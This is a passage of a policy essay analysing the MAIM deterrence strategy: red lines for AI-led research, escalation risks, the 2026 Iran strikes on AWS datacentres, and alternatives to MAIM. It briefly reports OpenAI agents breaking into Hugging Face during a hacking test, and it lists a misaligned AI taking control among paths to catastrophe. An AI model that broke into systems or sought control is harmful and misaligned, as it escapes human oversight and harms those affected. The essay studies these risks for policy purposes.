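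Anthropic and OpenAI produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

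None of this is a recursion as the original paper defines it, because people still direct the research. A rival that applied the definition literally in September 2026 could have said that neither company had crossed the line. Such a clear line is useful because it also lets a developer know when it should be safe from attack. But the rival could not have predicted when either company would cross it. If the share that Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, with its odds still growing at the rate that took it from 1% to 26%, it would pass 90% by February 2027. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, or whether either is.

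A rival that wanted more warning could have chosen an earlier line, but each possible choice has a different weakness:

| Possible line | Can a rival see it? | How closely it follows the danger | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power at one site | Yes, largely by satellite | Loosely, because the site may only serve customers | The record was doubling about every seven months |
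| AI writes most of a company's code | Only through company reports or spies | Loosely, because people may still choose every experiment | Anthropic reported more than 80% in May |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | Only through company reports or spies | More closely, depending on what "leads" means | Anthropic reported 26% in August |
| AI does the research without human direction | Perhaps only through insiders | Most closely | Neither company claimed it |

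The red lines that are easiest to monitor are the poorest indicators of danger. The number of agents is also a poor indicator. Hendrycks's example of a red line involves a fleet of thousands of AIs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages in the July hacking test, but they were not doing AI research. The difference between a recursion and heavy use of AI is whether people still choose the experiments and judge the results, and an outsider would need access to a company's work logs to find out.

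For now, rivals learn much of this because the companies publish it, but MAIM could discourage the companies from doing so. If Beijing announced that it would sabotage any laboratory whose AI led half of its research, Anthropic would have good reason to stop publishing its percentage or to define "leads" more strictly.

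## Whether sabotage would stay limited

Poor information would matter less if a mistaken attack did little harm and led to nothing worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend an escalation ladder, advance signals and remote datacentres partly for this reason.

In the September essay, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that "MAIM actually reduces the volatility that ASI development introduces" and lowers the risk of unjustified escalation. They are comparing a race under MAIM with a race without it. They do not promise that attacks would stay limited, and they could hardly do so, since the top step of MAIM's escalation ladder is a wider conflict. If a rival carried on despite milder sabotage, they write, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps", but they do not say what those steps would be.

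### Threats against the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of a threat to sabotage is that the target can make threats of its own. Their example is the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration threatened possible nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks. Under the review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include a major non-nuclear attack on civilians or infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the option open for a narrow range of such attacks.

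Nobody would expect a broken cooling system to start a nuclear war, but a missile that destroyed a large datacentre in Texas could. The threat of retaliation is therefore weak against mild sabotage and strong against the severe attacks that could delay a project for a long time. So the sabotage most likely to stay limited is also the easiest for a determined rival to tolerate.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, a threat to fire missiles at datacentres would be a bluff, and Washington might treat it as one, though it could not be sure. Each government would be betting that the other would give way first, and would have a reason to seem reckless, for instance by promising massive retaliation in advance. This can lead to a war that neither government wants, because such promises are hard to take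 back. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection.

### Pressure to go further

Even a saboteur that fears retaliation has a reason to continue if its attack fails. If Abecassis is right that a state has to threaten wider punishment when its sabotage only delays a rival, the conflict could escalate without either side making a mistake. For example, if developers restore a corrupted training run from a saved copy, the government that corrupted it has to accept failure or attack something more valuable.

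Abecassis argues that using the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections could also lead to wider attacks. He calls the plan circular if a state needs those same inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed a red line. To avoid this problem, he argues, the state would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI research. He thinks such coercion may be unprecedented, and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Spying could also avoid the problem, because it doesn't require the rival's consent, but only if the spies can tell a recursion from ordinary work.

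Announcing the ladder in advance could add to the pressure to escalate. A government that has told its rival that missiles will follow hacking loses credibility if it stops at hacking. It could describe the steps as options without committing to any, but its rival would then know less about what to expect, and informing the rival is part of the ladder's purpose.

Secrecy also makes the lower steps less safe than they look. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a covert cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. A maiming attack targets AI research, but it could have the same effect if the victim's armed forces relied on the damaged models.

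Gradual escalation also requires patient governments. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the United States should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Recommending such a response in an exercise is easier than ordering it in office, but these participants held roughly the belief on which MAIM depends, and it made them less patient.

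### Dangers that any race would bring

Rehman and colleagues, and later Arnold, warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM. They write, "If states are rational, and if cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable."

Writers who do not defend MAIM agree that an AI race would be dangerous even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union moved towards automatic retaliation with its "dead hand" system. They add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

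The reply therefore shows that the danger exists without the policy, but not whether adopting the policy would raise or lower it. Hendrycks and Khoja need a separate argument for that, and they offer one in their list of stabilising measures. The critics also need a further argument, since listing ways MAIM could lead to war does not show that war would be less likely without it.

The comparison depends on how many attacks states carry out and how likely each attack is to start a war. If there are *n* attacks, and each has an independent chance *e* of starting a war, the chance that at least one of them does so is

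1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race without MAIM would bring five attacks, each with a 10% chance of starting a war. The overall chance of war is then about 41%. Suppose also that the ladder, the signals and the remote sites cut the risk of each attack to 2%:

| Number of attacks under MAIM | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 26 | 41% |
| 40 | 55% |

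With these numbers, the policy makes war less likely as long as it leads to no more than 26 attacks. If the threat deterred both states from racing, there might be no attacks at all, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. But less dangerous attacks would probably also be more frequent. One reader of Delaney's review forecast years of persistent low-level sabotage, which could bring far more than 26 attacks. The risk per attack might also fall if governments grew used to sabotage, or rise if they accumulated grievances over it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue only that each attack would be less dangerous and that the threat would restrain the race. They do not consider whether their measures might make sabotage more common.

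### When states attack first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider how often states would attack. They set out the conditions that push states towards preventive war, apply them to three scenarios involving AGI, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that escalation is unavoidable. Some of the difference is in wording, because Burdette and Demelash are writing about war, while Hendrycks and Khoja could count a cyberattack as escalation. But if war is unlikely anyway, a policy meant to prevent it has less benefit, and even a small added risk counts against the policy.

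Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their framework at length in his newsletter. According to the passages in Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and when it thinks that force would prevent this at an acceptable cost. Burdette and Demelash identify four variables, and MAIM's measures would affect them in different ways:

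| Variable | Likely effect of MAIM's measures |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Talks about red lines could teach leaders to expect a large and sudden shift, though inspections might calm them |
| How well an attack would work | Exposed projects and better tools for cyberattack make success more likely |
| What an attack would cost | Milder options, remote sites and more tolerant norms make it cheaper |
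| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Regular talks and a ladder both sides understand could make it seem less so |

MAIM can't easily avoid its effects on an attack's chance of success and the burden on the attacker. A threat is believable when the other side thinks an attack would work and the attacker could bear the consequences, and these same conditions tempt a government to attack. Burdette and Demelash want to increase the burden on attackers by spreading AI development across hardened, redundant datacentres. The mutual vulnerability that Hendrycks and Khoja want to preserve would reduce that burden.

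Clark also points out that leaders who believe AGI will transform the balance of power are more likely to attack to protect their position, so experts who explain the technology to them may be adding to the danger. He thinks most people would still favour informing policymakers, but he does not consider this a complete answer. Leaving leaders uninformed would not solve this problem for MAIM, because a government that expects little from superintelligence has no reason to threaten sabotage over it.

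The later version of the working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also keeps the conclusion that preventive attacks are relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly describe the opposite case, in which a state that is falling behind disrupts the leader. But a leader could call its follower's project destabilising and use the same methods of sabotage to stay ahead, probably with better hacking systems. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that such a leader would be bidding for dominance and therefore a legitimate target, but by then its rivals might be too weak to do much about it. The finding is somewhat uncertain because it comes from scenarios, and no state has yet had a monopoly on AGI to protect.

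### The Iranian precedent

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" to explain how preemption differs from nuclear retaliation. They don't claim the comparison proves that sabotage stays limited, but it is their only real case of one state using force to stop another's technological project, and it looked fairly encouraging when they published it in September 2025.

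Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar the next day, but it gave notice beforehand, and President Trump thanked it for the warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The warning worked as signals are meant to work under MAIM, since it let Iran respond without killing Americans and gave Washington a reason to stop.

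The peace lasted about eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury and the Israelis called Roaring Lion (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). Iran sent drones against targets in the Gulf states. Within days an American submarine had sunk an Iranian ship in the Indian Ocean (FOX LA, *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability*), and officials were urging Americans to leave the Middle East. In mid-September Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that the war showed no signs of easing.

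Over about sixteen years, the campaign against Iran went from a computer worm to explosions and assassinations, then to a short air war and finally to a long one. Nobody planned this escalation, and the nuclear programme was not its only cause. The United States and Israel also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups across the region, so it would be wrong to conclude that Stuxnet led to the war of 2026. But limited attacks did not settle the dispute, and each round gave both sides more reason to expect another.

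Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its enemies could escalate without fearing a nuclear reply. Two nuclear powers would probably be more careful. India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to stop. But neither believed that the other was months away from permanent dominance. A government that feared this would find it much harder to accept a ceasefire that let its rival's project continue.

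### Attacks on datacentres in the Iran war

During the war, drones also struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run computing services on a global scale. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the others can carry on if one fails, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

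The drones caused structural damage and cut the power, and the water used to put out fires ruined more equipment. Several large banks in the Emirates reported disruption, as did payment companies and a ride-hailing service. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier software failures, which had affected AWS customers around the world.

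More than six months later, the damaged sites were still mostly offline and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customers in both countries had lost data permanently. In July, the Revolutionary Guards and media linked to the Iranian state claimed that Iranian cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

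These attacks are weak evidence of how a state would react to a strike on its datacentres in peacetime, because the United States and Iran were already at war. Iran was also not trying to stop an AI project. On the MAIM ladder, attacks on datacentres come before hostilities spread to other targets, but Iran hit the datacentres a day after the wider war began.

The strikes are better evidence about signals. Tom's Hardware could not initially say whether Iran had aimed at AWS. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment. An American Air Force contractor told reporters that the government keeps its more sensitive work in facilities inside the United States, though he acknowledged that some contractor data might have been affected. If he was right, Iran misjudged what it was attacking even though the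 target was a commercial cloud site whose location and owner were public, and a state looking for a secret recursion would have a harder task.

Building datacentres in remote places would only partly limit the harm from sabotage. AP reports that AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of one another, with fast links to keep delays short. Sites that serve banks and shops need to be close to one another and to their customers. A company could put a datacentre that only trains models in a desert, but sabotaging one that also sells computing services would disrupt some of a city's daily life. Moving that site away from the city would protect the people who live nearby, but people who rely on its services would still be affected.

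A datacentre can also be outside its owner's country. The Emirates plan a complex that would use five gigawatts of power, and they have announced OpenAI as its first tenant. A rival that attacked an American project there would also be attacking the Emirates, which would add a third government to an escalation ladder designed for two. Hindustan Times reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. If American companies respond by building more of their datacentres at home, a rival would have to attack them on American soil, where the danger of nuclear retaliation is greatest.

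## Whether the alternatives are worse

The danger that sabotage could lead to war counts against MAIM only if another policy would be safer. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that none would be, and call MAIM "our best option to maintain stability". They claim that its proposals increase stability whether or not states cooperate. The phrase "least bad" option is a reader's paraphrase, which Hendrycks and Khoja never use, nor do Hendrycks and colleagues when they reject rival strategies in the original paper. It also ranks MAIM first, but it would concede that MAIM is dangerous in itself.

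The claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the best strategy also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Delaney observes that nobody can fully assess it without considering every other strategic vision of how states should develop superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider only a few.

### The strategies the original paper rejects

The hands-off strategy puts no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, so they oppose mandatory tests for weapons capabilities, would let companies sell advanced chips to any buyer, and want American developers to keep publishing model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would put dangerous capabilities within reach of adversaries and terrorists, and so is not a credible plan for national security.

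A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests reveal a hazardous ability such as autonomous hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want exactly those abilities. It adds that even a treaty would fail without verification, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

They also reject a state monopoly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that satellites would easily spot such a project and that rivals could attack it. They argue that China would not wait quietly while the United States either gained lasting dominance or lost control of the AI it had built.

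The objection to the hands-off strategy and the monopoly is that they would be dangerous. The objection to the moratorium is that it would not work, which leaves open whether a moratorium that states kept would be better than MAIM. History supports the doubts about unverified promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. But this is an argument for verification, which the more stable forms of MAIM also need. By August 2026 Khoja himself was proposing, with Choussat, a ban on autonomous AI research that resident inspectors would enforce, which is close to a verified moratorium on one activity.

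The objection to a monopoly is weak for a different reason. It assumes that rivals would sabotage the project, which is the descriptive claim that critics dispute. On Delaney's numbers, the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by six months is around 42%. A government that wanted dominance badly enough might accept those odds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a case against such a project that does not depend on sabotage. They list five ways in which a race could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

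- A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, takes control.
- A small group uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Rapid disruptions accumulate until societies can no longer recover.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

Most of the five would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. They also rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one still has to deal with the others. The two authors add that a very fast race makes loss of control more likely, and that a state that has lost control of its AI does not dominate anyone.

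### The contrast with a hardened race

Hendrycks and Khoja's conclusion contrasts MAIM with one alternative, "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence", which they say would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. It does not return to these three strategies. The contrast is persuasive as far as it goes, because a government that can neither see a rival's project nor interfere with it has to plan for the worst, and may decide to strike while it still can.

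But secrecy and protection are separate choices, and a state can make one without the other:

| | Rivals could disrupt the project | Rivals could not easily disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the project | MAIM in its stable form | Inspected but protected projects |
| Rivals cannot see the project | Guesswork and early sabotage | The opaque, hardened race |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the two situations in the bottom row, since they also describe the present default as "unstructured preemption". They do not discuss projects that are open to inspection but hard to attack. Mazarr's combination of mutual restraint and resilience comes closest to this case.

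They could reply that watching a rival approach dominance with no means of stopping it would be worse than knowing nothing. That would be true if one state were far ahead and close to a decisive advantage. If the two were nearly level, protection would remove much of the temptation to attack first, and inspection would ease the remaining fears. So the missing comparison depends on how likely a small lead is to become a large one, which is also disputed.

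### Earlier lines and stronger defences

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis keeps the threat of sabotage but would start with the earlier lines, at chip production or the concentration of computing power. This would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM lets it continue until it becomes destabilizing. Such lines would be easier to monitor and enforce but would delay some of AI's benefits. He suggests states also offer incentives, such as a share of those benefits.

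The earlier worked example shows when this trade is worthwhile. There the prize was worth 100, losing the whole AI programme cost 10, and giving up only the forbidden methods cost 2. Suppose an earlier line raises the cost of compliance from 2 to 8, because a state has to give up much more, but raises the chance of successful sabotage from 75% to 90%, because a chip factory is harder to hide than a recursion. The extra punishment needed to deter the state falls from 26 to 10. If the chance of success stayed at 75%, the punishment needed would rise to 34. An earlier line therefore helps only if it makes sabotage reliable enough to offset the higher cost of compliance.

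A limit on concentration would also become harder to introduce each year. When Abecassis wrote in April 2025, no site drew a gigawatt for AI. A limit set at the level of that time would now require the United States to dismantle or divide datacentres already running. Hendrycks and Khoja treat earlier lines only as a fallback, and do not compare their own regime with one built on earlier lines from the start.

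Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy of hardening, secrecy and threatened retaliation for the United States, which is closer to the race that Hendrycks and Khoja warn against than anything else in the four critiques. The warning therefore answers their proposal in part, though the September essay does not name it or discuss the threat of retaliation.

Delaney later recommended that people who prefer an American lead to MAIM combine hardening and retaliation with confidence-building measures and credible commitments, so that China would believe the United States did not intend to crush it. A race with such reassurance would be less frightening than the one Hendrycks and Khoja compare with MAIM. But the reassurance would face the commitment problem on which their own argument rests.

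### Negotiation and cooperation

The United States and China could instead agree on limits before either deploys a very advanced system. The agreement would have to settle what tests the system must pass and what its owner may use it for, because a rival would fear an obedient superintelligence as much as a disobedient one. Research on new medicines would probably be easy to accept, but research in fundamental physics would be harder because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. The states could monitor datacentres and chip purchases, or build systems that require permission from both governments before a large training run can begin.

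Hendrycks and Khoja give this possibility one sentence, and it covers only voluntary halts. They write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept one "without a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations". They do not compare MAIM with a negotiated agreement that has such a mechanism, because they think MAIM should lead to that agreement. This makes their claim easier to defend but less informative. If MAIM includes verification and enforcement by treaty, many advocates of cooperation could accept its final form and still reject the threats meant to produce it.

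Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fullest comparison between deterrence, racing and cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention their paper. They model two states that must each choose whether to race. On the view they oppose, the two states face a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in Root's opening game. They then lower the payoffs from racing, to allow for catastrophic risks and for the doubt that the winner would really dominate. Finally they raise the payoff from mutual restraint, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce those risks. The payoffs to one state change as follows:

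| Its choice | Rival holds back: before | Rival holds back: after | Rival races: before | Rival races: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The revised game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching what the other does. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. A state should hold back if

5*q* > 3*q* + (1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above one third. With the original payoffs, holding back is never the better choice, even if the rival is certain to do the same. The one-third threshold is only an illustration, since the two authors attach importance to the order of the payoffs and not to their size. But it shows what verification would contribute. In a Prisoner's Dilemma a state that knows its rival is holding back has an even better opportunity to cheat, while in a stag hunt the same knowledge gives it a reason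 to hold back as well.

They are undecided about deterrence. It could give safety research more time, and they think it would deserve particular attention if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was close. Like Delaney's reader, they expect cheaper training to limit how long it could last. It would work only if the important decision-makers on each side already believed in it, and there may always be an official who does not understand it. Deterrence could also affect alignment, since a state that relied on AI to police a hostile rival would have reason to build systems that seek power, though the authors admit that states would probably train AI to favour themselves anyway. They cannot say whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the higher risk of nuclear war.

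They are clearer about preferring cooperation than about how states would enforce it. They name economic sanctions as a baseline and acknowledge that few people have made concrete proposals for anything stronger. The lack of such proposals is the strongest point in Hendrycks and Khoja's favour, because sabotage is at least a means of enforcement that states already have.

States can cooperate on some things without enforcement. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A similar exchange on AI safety would not require anyone to threaten a datacentre, though it would not stop a bid for dominance. Rendall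 and colleagues also doubt that a race has begun. They find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that Washington has loosened some of its controls on chip exports. If they are right, one alternative to MAIM is to avoid starting the race it is meant to control.

### Deterrence as a route to cooperation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states reach cooperation through deterrence. They write that governments "are not going to rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", and that a deterrence regime offers "a realistic organic pathway" towards transparency. The threat of sabotage would make an all-out race unattractive, so states would prefer to see each other's projects and have some leverage over them. States could then use the escalation ladder and the means of inspection to enforce an agreement, and could press reluctant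 states to join.

The nuclear record partly supports this. Fear did lead the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. They set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their missile defences and offensive missiles in 1972, when each could destroy the other. But they did not agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 38 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff they describe to last for decades, so verification would have to come much sooner.

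Delaney agrees that two states in a MAIM equilibrium would both want good verification methods, and adds that without them each would feel pressure to break out before the other did. The pathway is therefore least stable before it is complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see how deterrence could provide more time and cooperation could make better use of it, but they warn that too much hostility could undermine most cooperation.

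The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder to accept. Verification can accidentally reveal sensitive information, and under MAIM the inspecting state has threatened to attack the site if it objects to what it finds. Its saboteurs could use the inspectors' notes on cooling systems, power supplies and staff. Ordinary arms control inspections can also help an attacker, but the inspecting governments do not usually present attack as the normal means of enforcement.

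### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Events in September 2026 allow a limited test of the claim about strong causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI.

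Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. On 26 September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In early October the dialogue was still at an early stage, with the next exchange due by November. An incident channel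 and a series of meetings do not by themselves let either country check what the other is building.

Nobody outside the two governments can say whether a threat of sabotage played any part, but events in the preceding months suggest a different motive. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a channel for incidents is a natural response to accidents of that kind. Fear of runaway systems may therefore be enough to bring about talks without any threat from a rival, as Choussat and Khoja expected in August when they placed sabotage behind other forms of persuasion.

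Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that each government already knew the other could disrupt its datacentres, and that this knowledge mattered even though nobody mentioned it. That may be true, but the claim would be almost impossible to test, because any agreement between two vulnerable countries would count as a success for deterrence. A more useful test will come if either country proposes inspections. Trump's refusal to slow down fits their view that governments will accept a halt only if they can check on a rival, though he may also have had economic reasons.

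### Delaney's three scenarios

Even if deterrence could lead to cooperation, a government would still have to decide whether the attempt was worth the danger of war. Delaney describes three outcomes that bear on this decision:

1. MAIM escalates, and a war between the United States and China becomes nuclear.
2. MAIM succeeds, and the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown.
3. China does not resort to sabotage, and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

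The value of the successful outcome is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future the two countries share. The value of the American race is the chance of solving alignment without that time, multiplied by the value of a future the United States dominates. The value of the war depends on how much of humanity's future would survive it.

Let *a* be the chance of solving alignment after a slowdown and *b* the chance in a race. Let *S* be the value of the shared future, *U* the value of the American one and *N* the value of what remains after a nuclear war. Failure to solve alignment counts as zero. If MAIM leads to war with probability *w* and otherwise succeeds, it is better than the race when

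(1 − *w*)*aS* + *wN* > *bU*

so, if *aS* is greater than *N*, the highest acceptable risk of war is

(*aS* − *bU*) / (*aS* − *N*)

Delaney gives no values for these, and the following ones are invented. In the starting case the two futures are each worth 100, a world after nuclear war is worth 20, and the slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%. Each other row changes one assumption:

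| Assumption | Value of the race | Value of a successful MAIM | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 70 | 40% |
| Nuclear war is as bad as failing at alignment | 50 | 70 | 29% |
| Alignment is easy (90% in a race, 95% after a slowdown) | 90 | 95 | 7% |
| Alignment is hard (30% in a race, 60% after a slowdown) | 30 | 60 | 75% |
| A shared future is worth 80 | 50 | 56 | 17% |
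| A shared future is worth 70 | 50 | 49 | None |

Someone who expects alignment to be easy should therefore reject MAIM over a fairly small risk of war, while someone who expects it to be very hard could accept a large one. How much a person values a shared future matters just as much. Someone who thinks a future shared with China would be worth 30% less than an American one should prefer the race in this example even if MAIM carried no danger.

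The answer also depends on which country makes the calculation. If Beijing valued an American future at 60 and kept the other starting assumptions, it would accept up to an 80% risk of war, twice the American figure. The country with the stronger reason to attempt sabotage would then also be more willing to let it escalate.

Delaney's third outcome includes no war. This favours the race, because Hendrycks and Khoja mainly argue that a race would provoke attacks anyway. If the race carried a 20% risk of nuclear war, its value in the starting case would fall from 50 to 44, and the highest acceptable risk under MAIM would rise from 40% to 52%. The scenarios also leave out a limited war and a race that neither country wins, which is why Delaney calls them illustrative.

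Supporters of MAIM and supporters of an American race would favor opposite policies. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should make China more aware of the risks of racing and more concerned about them, and should prepare war plans so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival. Supporters of an American race would consider it reckless to alarm Beijing. Delaney finds three measures that make sense on either view: research on verification, research on alignment, and efforts to make the American government take AI risks more seriously and monitor its own developers more closely.

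## Objections the replies did not take up

Hendrycks and Khoja left several objections that critics had already published out of their September essay. Research on verification, which Delaney recommends to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, would also help with one of them. Hendrycks touched on some of the same points in March, in the Lawfare interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). The interview predates the objections below, so his remarks can suggest answers but are not replies.

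### Threats that depend on inspections

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that the plan for obtaining inspections is circular, because a state is meant to win inspections by making a threat but may need those inspections to know when to carry it out. The objection matters because Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that deterrence can lead to cooperation depends on a first inspection.

The best answer in their own writing is Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that verification will "eventually" supplement spying and sabotage, which implies that spies would supply the first evidence and inspectors would improve on it later. Hendrycks was more specific with Frazier, claiming that China could read the leading American laboratories' internal messages by exploiting a single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service they use. He also wanted the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects.

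If he is right, China can escape the circle by itself. The United States would have more trouble, because Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, as Arnold notes in his AI Frontiers article. Washington would therefore gain far more from inspections than Beijing, which can already see a good deal, but it would have to extract them by threatening the projects it knows least about.

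A state could also make refusal the trigger. It would demand to inspect a particular site and threaten sabotage if the rival said no. Both sides would know about a refusal, so nobody would need a spy to detect it. But a refusal may prove little, because a company with trade secrets to protect might refuse too. Take the earlier assumption that one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and suppose that every real bidder refuses. If half of the harmless projects also refuse, the chance that a refusing project is a real bid is

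0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

If only one harmless project in twenty refuses inspection, the chance that a refusing project is dangerous rises to about 51%. Refusal is therefore good evidence of danger only once inspection has become routine. This favours starting with modest checks, such as chip counts, that an innocent developer would have little reason to refuse.

Iraq is the nearest thing to a precedent. In 2002 the United States threatened to invade it over banned weapons, without reliable knowledge of what Iraq still had, and Iraq let United Nations inspectors return that November. So a threat can win inspections before the threatening state knows whether its rival has done anything wrong. But the inspectors found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Abecassis warns that states would have to scrutinise transparency obtained by coercion before trusting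 it. Iraq's experience also gives the target state reason to worry that admitting inspectors won't prevent an attack. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, and a nuclear power could more easily have refused.

### Companies as the deterred party

A threat works only if it influences whoever makes the decision, and private companies run the leading American AI projects. Abecassis raised this complication in April 2025. In a later review, Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but grants that this describes China better than the United States.

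The earlier worked example had one state weighing the gains from winning the race against the losses from sabotage. If private companies are racing, the winner would keep much of the profit, while the whole country would face the danger of war. A company that stopped alone would lose its place to competitors, though it might gain if a foreign government sabotaged one of them.

Frazier asked Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the laboratories had a responsibility to slow down. Hendrycks replied that he did not expect them to halt voluntarily, because competition made their behaviour "roughly predetermined". He thought they would put at least 90% of their effort into raising money for more computing power, and that much of their published safety work made little difference. He advised people who wanted change to press their governments.

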